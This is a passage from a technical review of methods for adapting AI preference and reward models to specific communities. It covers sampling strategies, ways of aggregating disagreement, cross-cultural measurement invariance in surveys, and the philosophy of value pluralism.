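Unlike reward factorization, VPL doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of shared features, so it can represent more kinds of disagreement. But in Bose and colleagues' experiment on PRISM, VPL did worse than a single shared model. That experiment covered only individuals, and a community could supply more comparisons to encode than one person.

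#### Scoring replies against a stated profile

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses examples in context for a different purpose. Its method, few-shot comparative regression, has a language model score each candidate reply from 0 to 1 on attributes such as care, fairness and authority. The prompt contains five similar cases with scores derived from human annotations, and the model writes a reason before each score. A fixed rule then picks the reply whose scores are closest to a target profile.

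The examples therefore show the model how to score, and the preferences come entirely from the profile, so someone still has to find out what profile a community wants. A profile differs from a set of weights because it penalizes a reply for scoring above the target as well as below it. Suppose the target is 0.3 for autonomy and 0.9 for family duty. A reply scoring 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.1 from the target, while one scoring 0.9 and 1.0 is 0.61 from it. The rule picks the first, although the second serves both values better.

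Adams and colleagues report that their model was more accurate than several alternatives on two datasets. In these tests, the correct reply is the one whose annotated scores are closest to an artificially generated profile. The tests therefore measure how well the model reproduces the annotators' scores, not whether a community would approve of the chosen reply.

#### A claim of adaptation without bias

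In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) claim that a transformer can adapt without bias to preferences unlike any in its training data, provided it is also given how long people took to choose. They prove this for a transformer reduced to a single linear layer. That layer averages the feature differences in the local comparisons, with the sign of each set by the choice, and multiplies the average by weights fixed in training.

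Choices alone are not enough for such a layer, as a case with one feature shows. Suppose the people in the training data have a reward gap of 1 between two replies, so 73% choose the better one and 27% the other. The net share is the difference, 0.46, and the layer learns to multiply it by 2.16 to recover the gap. In a new community with a gap of 4, 98% choose the better reply and the net share is 0.96, so the layer gives a gap of only 2.1. It then predicts that 89% will choose that reply, and more local answers won't correct the error.

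Using response times removes the bias if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes. In this model, evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold, and a larger reward gap leads to a faster decision. In the example, the average time falls from 0.23 units to 0.12 when the gap rises from 1 to 4. Dividing net share by average time gives 2 and 8, which are exactly proportional to the gaps, so a fixed multiplier now works.

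Sun and colleagues say that even expressive transformers cannot adapt from choices alone, but their proof covers only a single linear layer. Ordinary logistic regression would recover the gap of 4 from the 98% choice rate without response times.

The guarantee also holds only as the amount of data grows without limit, and only under strong assumptions. The relevant features must be known and shared, the reward must be a weighted sum of them, and the new comparisons must have the same mix of feature differences as the training data. Many people must answer each comparison, and they must all weight the features identically, which no real community does. With chat replies, response times would also depend on how long each reply takes to read.

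In simulations with unfamiliar preferences, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5%. In the test on real people, 42 participants chose between pairs of foods. With 16 choices as context, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. But each participant had already rated every food, and the model used those ratings as features, so it had to learn only how people combine their ratings, not what they like.

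### Adding small community models

In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Sorensen and colleagues leave the large language model unchanged and add a separate small model for each community. They fine-tune each small model on text from its community, such as news and social media posts, which requires no preference labels. Every community model writes a comment on each question. The large model can summarise all the comments or answer using the one that best fits a requested group. To predict a population's answers, it computes answer probabilities given each comment and averages them, weighting each community by its share of the population.

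The default version has six community models, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. On OpinionQA, Feng and colleagues measured how often the system's top answer matched a group's most common one. ChatGPT's did so 53.1% of the time without the community models and 56.4% with them. With Llama 2 13B, their method reached 50.8%, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative. Groups defined by political party gained the most on average, as one would expect from political training text.

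Developers can add another community without retraining the other communities' models, but they need a large body of writing from the new community, which small communities may not have. The people who publish or post may also hold different views from those who don't. Running several models for every question also takes more compute.

### Labels, computation and inspection

| Route | Local data in the tests | Computation for a new community | What people can inspect |
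|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (GRAM) | 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons | Training the large model | Predictions |
| Probe alone | Up to 500 comparisons | Under a minute on one graphics processor | Scores, and weights on unnamed activations |
| Probe with label propagation | Up to 500 comparisons | Labelling up to 50,000 pairs, then training for up to 47 hours | Machine labels, before training |
| Group Preference Optimization | A group's answer shares on 15 or 20 questions | One pass through a small transformer | Predictions |
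| VPL | A few comparisons per person | One pass through the encoder | A code with no fixed meaning |
| Comparative regression | A target profile | Up to 30 language-model calls per decision | Scores on named attributes, with reasons |
| In-context reward adaptation | 4 to 16 choices with response times | One pass through a transformer | Predictions |
| Modular Pluralism | A body of community text | Fine-tuning a small model, then running it for every question | Each community model's comments |

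The low figures for context conditioning leave out the earlier training, which needs answers from many other people or groups. Comparative regression is the easiest to inspect, since a resident can look at a score for family duty and dispute it, although the reason the model writes down need not be what produced the score. (Human tests of fine-tuning against prompting come in a later section.)

Someone with a few hundred local comparisons can use a probe to rank candidate replies without changing the language model. This avoids a long training run and the risk of building the probe's errors into the language model. If the language model does have to change, local people can first check a random sample of the probe's labels. A hundred checks would measure the probe's accuracy to within about ten percentage points.

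## Whom to ask, how many people, and what to do when they disagree

A modeller who can afford 200 local comparisons could get one from each of 200 people or 20 from each of ten people. One person's answers resemble one another, so the second sample says less about the community. Barreto and colleagues worked out how much this matters for a preference model's loss. Suppose m raters each judge n comparisons, and the loss runs from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, a given model's average loss on the sample differs from its average loss in the whole population by at most

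(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. B is the variance between raters' average losses. More answers per rater reduce W/n but not B, so with a fixed number of raters the bound levels off above zero. With more raters, the bound falls towards zero, even if each rater gives only one answer. For a fixed total of mn comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater gives one answer.

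The same reasoning applies to a share, such as how often members of a community choose the family's option over the parent's independence. Its standard error is √(B/m + W/(mn)). The table assumes B = 0.05 and W = 0.20 for both the standard error and the bound, with δ = 0.05 for the bound.

| People | Answers each | Standard error of the share | Bound on the loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points | 0.10 |
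| 100 | 2 | 3.9 points | 0.12 |
| 40 | 5 | 4.7 points | 0.16 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.7 points | 0.37 |

Ten people with 20 answers each give about as precise an estimate as 42 people with one answer each. However many more answers those ten gave, the standard error would stay above 7 points.

But recruiting someone usually costs more than asking them another question. If recruiting a person costs nine times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per person is √((W/B) × 9), or six. A budget equal to the cost of 600 answers then covers 40 people answering six questions each, with a standard error of 4.6 points. If each person answers only one question, the same budget covers 60 people, with a standard error of 6.5 points.

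Fitting individual weights also requires more answers per person. One answer from each person is enough to fit a single set of weights for the community, but not to learn what any one member values. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on simulated users, an outside judge preferred the adapted replies to the original ones 77% of the time after five answers per user, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. Barreto and colleagues' model adapted well to simulated people with about 30 answers each. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that a single best estimate of someone's weights is unreliable when data are scarce, so they estimate a distribution of weights for each user and give uncertain estimates less influence in training.

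A modeller who only wants to know how much members differ can manage with less. Collecting two answers from each of 100 people, instead of one from each of 200, makes it possible to estimate B and raises the standard error of the share only from 3.5 to 3.9 points.

### Who ends up in a small sample

All these figures apply to a random sample of the community. Suppose 30% of a migrant community speaks the national language fluently. Among fluent speakers, 65% think an elderly mother should stay in her own flat, compared with 35% of everyone else, so the true share is 44%. The modeller recruits 200 people through an online panel, and 160 of them are fluent speakers. The sample will give about 59%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 66%.

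If the unadapted source model predicted 34%, it would be ten points too low but would still predict the majority view correctly. Its squared error would be 0.010, compared with an expected 0.024 for the sample of 200. A random sample of about ten people would have been as accurate as that sample of 200.

Held-out answers from the same panel won't reveal the problem. A modeller who uses them to choose how strongly to correct the source model will find that it predicts badly and that a large correction helps. Poststratifying by language could bring the estimate back to 44%, but the standard error would be 5.4 points because only 40 people would represent 70% of the community.

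Vaccination surveys show how large such errors can get, because official records give the true figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India in 2021. One typically had 25,000 respondents, who were not a random sample, and overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points. The other, a designed survey of about 2,700 people, had an average error of 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data" reports that 29 of 34 German surveys missed the vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59 by more than chance would explain. The median error was 9.8 points. Vaccinated people may be more willing to answer health surveys, so errors in surveys about values could be smaller or larger. Surveys about values usually can't be checked against official records.

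Convenient samples can also make a community look too much like the source population. *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* reports a study of how people in 15 countries perceive rhythm. In the non-Western countries, students and online participants resembled Americans much more than the people researchers recruited in person did. If the same holds for moral judgments, an online sample would make the needed correction look smaller than it is.

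Asking community leaders introduces different errors. A leader's report of what 500 members think is one person's impression, so ten such reports are a sample of ten. Leaders are often older than the members and may owe their position to the views they hold. They can help recruit people who would ignore a stranger, but the people each leader recruits are likely to think alike. If ten leaders recruit 20 people each and the answers within each group correlate at 0.1, the 200 respondents give about as much information as 69 independent ones.

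### Choosing the questions

A comparison is worth asking about when the models that are still plausible predict different answers. Suppose the modeller thinks the target community has either the source weights or the target weights from the elder-care example, with equal probability. Both models make the same prediction when two pieces of advice differ only in cost, so an answer to that comparison wouldn't help tell them apart. The models give probabilities of 0.65 and 0.33 that someone prefers staying in the flat to moving in with the daughter. One answer to this comparison provides 0.07 bits of information on average, and identifying the right model takes one bit. If the two options differed twice as much on both features, the probabilities would be 0.77 and 0.20, and an answer would provide 0.25 bits on average.

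A prediction near 0.5 doesn't mean that a question will help a modeller choose between two models. If both models predict 0.5, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but gives no evidence about which model is right. PReF's active queries avoid this problem because they target uncertainty about the weights.

The choice of respondents can also depend on earlier answers. In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a fine-tuned language model to pick the question whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about a set of target questions. They then group similar people using a neural network that links people through their demographic traits and answers, and ask the question of the person nearest the centre of each group. The network predicts everyone else's answers, and the cycle repeats.

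They trained the system on people in the American South and tested it on people in the West. On an election survey, with 10% of the respondents answering each question, its accuracy on the target questions was 17% higher in relative terms than the best alternative's after one round and 13% higher after four. In one set of trials, raising the share of people who answered from 10% to 50% increased accuracy after four rounds only from 48.8% to 50.7%.

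The West and the South share a country and a questionnaire, which makes the transfer easier than it would be for many communities. The method also assumes that people with similar traits and answers will agree on the next question. Because it chooses respondents by their position in the network, their average answer isn't an unbiased estimate for the community. A modeller who wants to measure or correct the adapted model's errors still needs to choose some people and questions at random. Random questions might also reveal a concern missing from all the candidate models.

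#### Deciding whose predictions to improve

A budget spent on the most informative answers may go mostly to people whom the model already predicts fairly well. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a method that makes this choice explicit, called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA). A language model first predicts every person's choice on every comparison, and a limited number of real answers then replace some of those predictions. Each person i has a utility U_i, which is one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A real answer counts as having no error. WAPA chooses which answers to buy so as to maximise

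Σ w_i (U_i + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The weight w_i lets the operator favour a chosen group. If ρ is 1, WAPA maximises the weighted average utility. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the labels represent badly. With ρ = −5, a small improvement for someone with utility 0.75 counts 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone with utility 0.85.

The true errors are unknown before anyone answers, so WAPA estimates them using predictions from three other language models. If the first model gives a choice a probability of 0.2 and the others average 0.9, the estimated squared error is 0.58. If all four models give 0.5, it is 0.25. WAPA therefore prioritises confident predictions that conflict with the other models' predictions. It requests one answer at a time, always the one with the largest estimated gain, and Ding and colleagues prove that this maximises the estimated objective exactly.

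The main tests of WAPA used collections of simulated people with synthetic preferences. In the African collection, average utility was 81.9% with no real answers. Collecting 20% of the answers raised it to 85.5% with random selection, 86.8% with selection of the least certain predictions, and 90.4% with WAPA. These gains come partly from replacing predictions with real answers, since removing the error from a random fifth of the labels accounts for all of the random method's gain.

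Training a language model on the resulting labels is the more useful test. Across four collections, WAPA with 20% real answers achieved 75 to 86% of the improvement from using only real answers, while the best competing method achieved 50 to 59%. The absolute difference between the two methods was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

The operator's priorities also affected the trained models much less than the dataset. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people and setting ρ to −5 raised the utility of that group's labels by about four points. But in two collections where Ding and colleagues trained models under four priority settings, no utility measure for the people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points. These results come from simulated people and a small language model, so they may not hold more widely.

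### When members disagree

Suppose 55% of a community thinks the mother should move in with her daughter. Their second choice is a sheltered flat nearby, and their last is staying alone. The other 45% put the flat first, staying alone second and the daughter's home last. In another community, the same two groups make up 95% and 5%.

If the modeller records only the majority's choice for each pair of options, the two communities produce identical data. In both, the daughter's home beats each alternative and the sheltered flat beats staying alone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many prominent developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they fit a reward model. The model then ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call Copeland's rule.

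#### An average reward

Keeping every individual answer preserves the size of the split. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks options by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative. This holds when data are plentiful and the model can give each option any reward. In the divided community, the daughter's home scores 0.55. The sheltered flat scores (0.45 + 1)/2, or 0.725, because everyone prefers it to staying alone, so the model ranks it first. In the 95/5 community, the daughter's home scores 0.95 and the sheltered flat 0.525, so the model ranks the daughter's home first.

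The divided community gets a compromise that nobody ranks last, which may be what it would want. But the same rule tends to favour bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Its ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the data, and language models produce many paraphrases of one answer. If the candidates included nine versions of the sheltered-flat advice, each would score 0.545, since people are indifferent between the versions. The daughter's home would then rank first with 0.55, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

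Training a chat assistant on the reward can erase the split again. The usual method multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If two replies were equally likely before training, and 55% of people prefer one while 45% prefer the other, the assistant gives the more popular reply 55% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 10.

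#### A distribution of answers

A model can instead predict the shares themselves, 55% and 45%, and leave the decision to whoever uses it. This suits questions about what the community thinks, and it lets an assistant tell a user that opinion is divided, but the shares don't settle which advice to give. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a 51/49 split. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. They propose finding out who the user is before choosing, which helps with private advice but not with a decision that binds everybody, such as what a town's care service should offer.

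#### A jury of individual models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a vote among models of individual people. New participants answer a small set of the original comparisons. The developer freezes the shared reward features and fits only each newcomer's weights on them, which may be negative. When the assistant has several candidate replies, each model in a jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Doubling all of a juror's weights doesn't change their ranking, so people with extreme weights get no extra influence, but the vote also ignores how strongly people feel.

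The paper's demonstration uses simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Their preferences depend on six known moral features, including care, loyalty and authority. The fitted weights ranked 86 to 91% of pairs of new replies in the same order as the true weights. Real people would be harder to fit, because the developer would have to learn the features as well as the weights.

Four voting rules then chose replies to three questions, with juries of 30. With jurors from a single century, the four rules chose the same reply in seven of nine cases. With jurors from different centuries, the rules chose the same reply to only one of the three questions. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, the most frequent winner on the marriage question won in only 41% of 200 random mixed juries. Under Borda and Copeland, a different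 reply won most often, in 70% and 80% of juries respectively.

A jury of 30 is small for a divided community. If members split 55/45, about 23% of randomly drawn juries will favor the minority's option, and another 12% will tie. With 300 jurors, the minority's option wins about 4% of the time. But if each juror answers 20 comparisons, 300 jurors must give 6,000 answers, and the original budget of 200 answers covers only ten jurors.

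A small community could build a larger jury by keeping people from earlier rounds of recruitment. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* bounds the harm from outdated views. If the distribution of members' weights moves by at most d between rounds, drawing the jury equally from the last k rounds adds at most (k − 1)d/2 to its distance from the current community. Four rounds with d = 0.02 would add no more than 0.03.

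| Method | 55/45 community | 95/5 community |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label for each pair | Daughter's home | Daughter's home |
| Average reward | Sheltered flat | Daughter's home |
| Distribution of first choices | 55% daughter's home, 45% sheltered flat | 95% daughter's home, 5% sheltered flat |
| Jury of 30, instant-runoff vote | Daughter's home in about 64% of juries, sheltered flat in 23%, tie in 12% | Daughter's home |

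### Who counts as a member

The split depends on how the community is defined, and no amount of data can settle which definition to use. Suppose a neighbourhood has 400 people who migrated as adults, 300 of their grown children and 200 neighbours from other backgrounds. Moving in with the daughter appeals to 80% of the first group, 30% of the second and 20% of the third. It has 80% support if the community means only the migrants, 59% if it includes their children and 50% if it means everyone who lives there.

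In most of the adaptation experiments described so far, researchers defined communities by whatever the dataset recorded, such as country, age or party. A service that acts on a community's behalf needs a better justification for its definition. People could say whether they belong, or an association could use its membership list. Self-identification may admit people whom other members reject, and a membership list leaves out people who have drifted away or been excluded by the leaders. If modellers record how each respondent is connected to the community, they can at least recompute the results under several definitions and show members where the answer changes.

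*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* likewise argues that the choice of jury, questions and voting rule affects whose values count, and that without public input a vote among models could look democratic while producing unrepresentative results. Community members could be asked to settle these matters, including which dilemmas belong in the questionnaire, before anyone collects comparisons. Otherwise a developer could try several community boundaries and voting rules and keep the combination whose result it prefers.

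## When the same question measures different things

Even a random sample of the right people can mislead a modeller if those people interpret or answer a question differently from the source population. A translator may have chosen a milder word, or people in one community may be quicker to tick "strongly agree". A correction fitted to the resulting gap in answers includes this artefact as if it were a difference in values, much as Bastani's diabetes model picked up differences in how staff recorded obesity.

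Such artefacts can reverse a comparison. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people anywhere else in India, yet they report far more illness. In Bihar, where lives are short, people report very little. Americans report even more illness than Keralans do.

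### How an intercept can look like a value

Take the survey statement "Grown children should look after their ageing parents", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A simple model of each answer is

answer = intercept + loading × value + noise

The value is how much the person cares about family duty. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit, and the intercept is the average answer of people whose value is zero.

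Suppose the average value is 0.5 and the loading is 0.8 in both communities. The intercept is 3.0 in the source population but 3.5 in the target community, because the translator used a verb closer to "respect", which more people agree with. The average answers are then 3.4 and 3.9. A modeller who assumes equal intercepts will estimate the target community's average value as (3.9 − 3.0)/0.8, or 1.13, more than twice the true average.

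Collecting more answers won't reveal the mistake. With 200 local answers and a standard deviation of 1, the half-point gap is seven standard errors from zero. The correction will also improve predictions of held-out answers to the same question, because local people do average 3.9 on it. The correction is fine if the modeller only wants to predict answers to that translated question, but it does harm when the model then uses an inflated weight on family duty to choose between pieces of advice.

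Response styles can have similar effects. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which raises the intercepts. Others favour the ends of the scale, which mostly increases the loadings.

### Three levels of invariance

A single question can't separate the intercept from the value, so researchers ask several questions about the same value and test which parts of the model are the same in every group. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing on the same scale in different groups. There are three levels of measurement invariance.

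| Level | What the groups share | What a modeller can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the value | Whether the questions hang together in the same way |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How much members differ, and how the value relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average values |

Suppose older people in both communities value family duty one unit more than younger people do. If the loading is 0.8 in both communities, the age gap in answers is also 0.8 in both, even if the intercepts differ. If the target community's loading were 0.4, its age gap in answers would be 0.4, and it would look half as divided by age as the other community even though the two are equally divided.

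To test for invariance, researchers first fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups, and finally the intercepts too. Invariance fails at a step if the added constraint makes the model fit much worse. A common rule allows a fit index with a maximum of 1 to fall by at most 0.01.

*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* applies these tests to World Values Survey questions about what is essential to democracy. Three items were supposed to capture an authoritarian idea of democracy: the army takes over when the government is incompetent, religious authorities interpret the laws, and people obey their rulers. These failed even the configural test, with loadings that were positive in some countries and negative in others. The item on obedience could mean submitting to a dictator or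 just obeying the law, which every democracy needs. Three liberal items, on free elections, civil rights and women's equality, correlated with one another in nearly every country. But they failed the scalar test, so by the usual standard countries' averages on them are not comparable.

Passing the tests doesn't prove comparability either. Suppose people in the target community tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and this adds half a point to their answers on three statements about family duty, all with loadings of 0.8. A rise of 0.63 in their actual sense of duty would produce the same averages, so the scalar test wouldn't detect the bias. A statement worded the other way, such as "Parents should not expect help from their children", would distinguish the two explanations, because the habit of agreeing would raise the answers to it, while a stronger sense of duty would lower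 them.

A change of interview method could have a similar effect on every item. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European Social Survey let people fill in the questionnaire themselves, while the rest kept interviewers. People tend to give fewer respectable-sounding answers when no interviewer is present. Bratt (2025, *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*) uses this round to check whether invariance tests detect a known difference in method. He concludes that passing the tests does not guarantee comparable answers.

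### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Much research on how values differ between countries relies on indices that combine several World Values Survey questions into one score. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested such indices and found they were not invariant across countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) reports that he and Hermann Dülmer tried to test the index of self-expression values, but the countries differed so much that the fitting procedure never converged on a solution.

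Welzel and Inglehart, who had developed the indices, replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015) that researchers should judge an index by its links to things outside it. On this view, an index measures something real if countries' scores correlate with, say, their level of democracy as theory predicts, even if its items correlate differently from place to place. Defenders also say the items can define a concept without reflecting a single underlying attitude. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a survey can measure by adding up beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine.

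Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) showed in *Non-Invariance?* that when countries' averages are far apart, the limits of the answer scale alone make the items correlate differently. Suppose that in one country half the people accept divorce and 5% accept abortion. Even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers is only 0.23. In a country where half accept each, it could reach 1. The items would then fail an invariance test even though people in both countries understood them the same way. Welzel and colleagues also report that failing the tests made no difference to how the indices related to other variables.

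In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) answered that factor models designed for ordered categories deal with the scale problem. These models treat each yes or no as showing whether a continuous attitude is above or below a threshold. In the divorce example, such a model could recover a near-perfect correlation between the two attitudes in both countries. They also argued that checking an index against outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. They gave two examples in which ignoring failed invariance substantially distorted the conclusions.

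Their point about outside variables is strong, because a bias can itself produce the expected correlations. If people in democracies were more willing to give tolerant-sounding answers, an index of tolerance would correlate with democracy even if actual tolerance were the same everywhere. *Evidence of Validity Does Not Rule Out Systematic Bias* supports this with earlier research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations, and data from the World Values Survey's choice index. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues stood by the claim that differences in averages create non-invariance on closed scales, and offered a mathematical proof.

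Bratt asked how much the failures matter in practice, using questions on social and political trust from 546,954 respondents in 39 European countries. The questions failed the scalar test. Bratt then compared each country's plain average with its score from alignment, a method that allows some loadings and intercepts to differ between countries. The two correlated at 0.98 or higher in every survey round, but the plain averages made the countries look more distinct than they were. For social trust, 3 to 6% of country pairs had overlapping confidence intervals with plain averages, compared with 5 to 8% with aligned scores.

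This is more reassuring for someone ranking many European countries on trust than for someone adapting a model to one community. Even with a correlation of 0.98, the typical discrepancy is a fifth of the standard deviation between countries, and as Bratt notes, one or two countries can be far off while the rest agree almost perfectly. The aligned scores also depend on the quality of the model used to produce them, and alignment can't remove a bias that affects every question equally.

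For a preference model, the most useful outside variable is what people in the target community choose. Suppose a modeller uses survey answers as an input and estimates the weight on those answers from local choices between pieces of advice. A uniform half-point shift in the answers then doesn't affect the predictions, because the fitted constant absorbs it. The shift does distort predictions if the modeller takes the relationship between answers and choices from the source population, which is tempting when the local sample contains only survey answers.

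### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented person whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. King and colleagues reason that the invented person is the same for everyone, so differences in the ratings show how people use the scale. If answers contained no noise, two vignettes would be enough to put everybody on a common scale:

corrected value = (own rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

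Suppose respondents rate how important family duty is to them from 1 to 10. They also rate Anna, who phones her mother once a month, and Maria, who gave up her job to care for hers. Someone in the source population gives herself 6, Anna 3 and Maria 9. Someone in the target community gives herself 7, Anna 5 and Maria 9. Both place themselves halfway between Anna and Maria, so both have a corrected value of 0.5, although their own ratings differ by a point.

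King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. One of the vignettes described Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and suffers in silence. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the correction, the Mexicans' ratings were higher than those of the Chinese respondents.

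There was no independent measure of political influence to check this against, but there was one for eyesight. People in China and Slovakia rated their own vision about equally. The vignettes showed that Slovaks applied a higher standard, and correcting for this put Chinese respondents' vision clearly below Slovaks'. An eye chart test gave the same ranking.

The method needs two assumptions. People must use the scale the same way for themselves as for the invented characters, and everyone must see the same level of the quality in each vignette. The second is harder to defend for values than for eyesight. One community might see Maria as devoted to her mother, while another assumes she was after the inheritance or had no choice. If the communities read the vignettes differently, the correction adds a new error that can't be detected from the corrected numbers.

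Each vignette is another question, so vignettes also use up a small budget quickly. King and colleagues typically used five to seven but found that two or three well-chosen ones gave much of the benefit. A modeller who replaces the simple formula with a statistical model can ask the vignettes of only a random subset of the local sample.

### Finding the questions that misbehave

Researchers can also check whether individual questions work differently across groups, a problem called differential item functioning. They compare people from two communities who gave similar answers to the other questions about the same value. If these people still differ on one question, the modeller can drop that question or give it a separate intercept in the target community. This comparison would catch the mistranslated statement about looking after parents, if the other questions about family duty were translated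 well.

King and colleagues point out that testing each question against the rest is circular, because a suspect question becomes part of the standard when another is tested. By a common rule, researchers can still compare averages if at least half of the questions work the same way in every group. But most of the questions can share a fault, as they would if people agreed with everything.

Alignment tolerates more variation between countries. For the three liberal democracy items, between 37% and 55% of countries had intercepts that differed significantly from the rest, well above the 20% to 29% that various guidelines allow. Yet in simulations based on the fitted model, alignment recovered the countries' averages with correlations above 0.98. Because the simulations assumed that the fitted model was true, they show that alignment can handle this much variation, but they don't show that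 the averages estimated from the real data are right.

### Choices in place of ratings

If a respondent adds half a point to every rating, the half point cancels when two options are compared, which is a good reason to collect pairwise choices. Survey researchers sometimes get a similar effect by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their answers, but this also removes any real tendency to care more about everything.

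A project can also turn ratings into preference pairs. *CARE* (2025) did this with ratings from Chinese, Arab and Japanese native speakers, who scored how well replies matched their culture's expectations. A generous rater and a strict one can produce the same pairs this way. But if a rater gives both replies the top score, the result is a tie, even if asking the rater to compare them directly would have revealed a preference.

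Asking people to choose between options doesn't remove artefacts that affect only one of the options. If the local term for "sheltered flat" suggests an institution for the destitute, people will choose it less often, and the model will learn that they dislike sheltered housing. Choices also don't measure the overall level of approval, so a community that likes both options looks the same as one that dislikes both.

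Using choices between chatbot replies avoids another mismatch. Zhang and colleagues object that almost all earlier work on whether language models match different cultures' preferences relied on social surveys, which don't ask about language models. Someone who strongly agrees that children should care for their parents may still not want an assistant to lecture them about it. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the same everyday prompts to people and to models.

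### Asking people what a question means

The most direct check is what survey researchers call cognitive interviewing, which means asking a few local people to explain a question in their own words and say how they arrived at their answer. King and colleagues had considered describing a very healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometres. In interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa said that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill. They would have rated that person as less healthy than someone who could run only five kilometres.

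Interviews can uncover a fault that every question shares, which the statistical tests miss. But the modeller can't tell from a dozen interviews how far a misunderstanding moves the community's average. To measure that, they could write two translations and give each to a random half of the local sample. With 100 people per version and a standard deviation of 1, a wording effect of half a point would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

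## What value pluralism says about how communities differ

Some differences between communities' answers remain after a modeller has corrected for mistranslations and response styles. For example, when asked where a mother should live, people in one town choose her daughter's home and people in another choose her own flat, although everyone understood the question. One explanation is value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and don't reduce to one another.

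### Berlin and Ross

The best-known statement of value pluralism comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988). Berlin thought the ends people live for are many but limited in number, because other people must be able to recognise them as something a human being could live for. For example, someone who would never choose a warrior's life can still understand why a warrior values courage. Berlin called these ends objective for much the same reason.

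Values can conflict between cultures, between groups in one culture and within a single person. In one of Berlin's examples, one person believes in always telling the truth, while another thinks the truth is sometimes too painful and destructive to tell. Berlin denied that one of the two values must be false. Both are worth pursuing, but nobody can fully achieve both.

W. D. Ross had defended a similar view about duties. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he argued against the theory that an act is right whenever it produces the most good. Suppose keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to, and breaking it would do 1,001 units for someone else. The theory requires breaking the promise. Ross thought this was clearly wrong, so a promise must count for something beyond the good it does.

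Ross's list of basic duties includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, acting justly, helping others and not harming them. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it holds unless a weightier one overrides it. A person who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if that would prevent a serious accident. Ross gave no formula for weighing duties and left it to judgment in each case. Two communities could therefore accept his whole list and still disagree about the elderly mother.

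### Monism, relativism and reasonable pluralism

Three other views are easy to confuse with value pluralism.

| View | Claim | What it implies when two communities disagree about the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Value pluralism | There are several basic values | Each community may be serving a real value at the expense of another |
| Monism | There is one basic value, such as well-being | The better choice is the one that produces more of that value |
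| Relativism | Moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's standards | Both judgments may be true, each for its own community |
| Reasonable pluralism | Free people who reason well will go on holding different outlooks | Basic political rules should not depend on either outlook alone |

A monist can accept that autonomy and family duty both matter, provided they matter because they contribute to well-being. Pluralists reply that this makes regret hard to explain, because if only well-being counts and the daughter's home offers more of it, nothing is lost by giving up the flat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) includes the philosopher Thomas Hurka's answer that someone who gives ten units of pleasure to one person, instead of five to another, can regret that the other got none. Pluralists would say that this explains regret on behalf of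 the person who got none, but not the sense that a moral claim has gone unmet.

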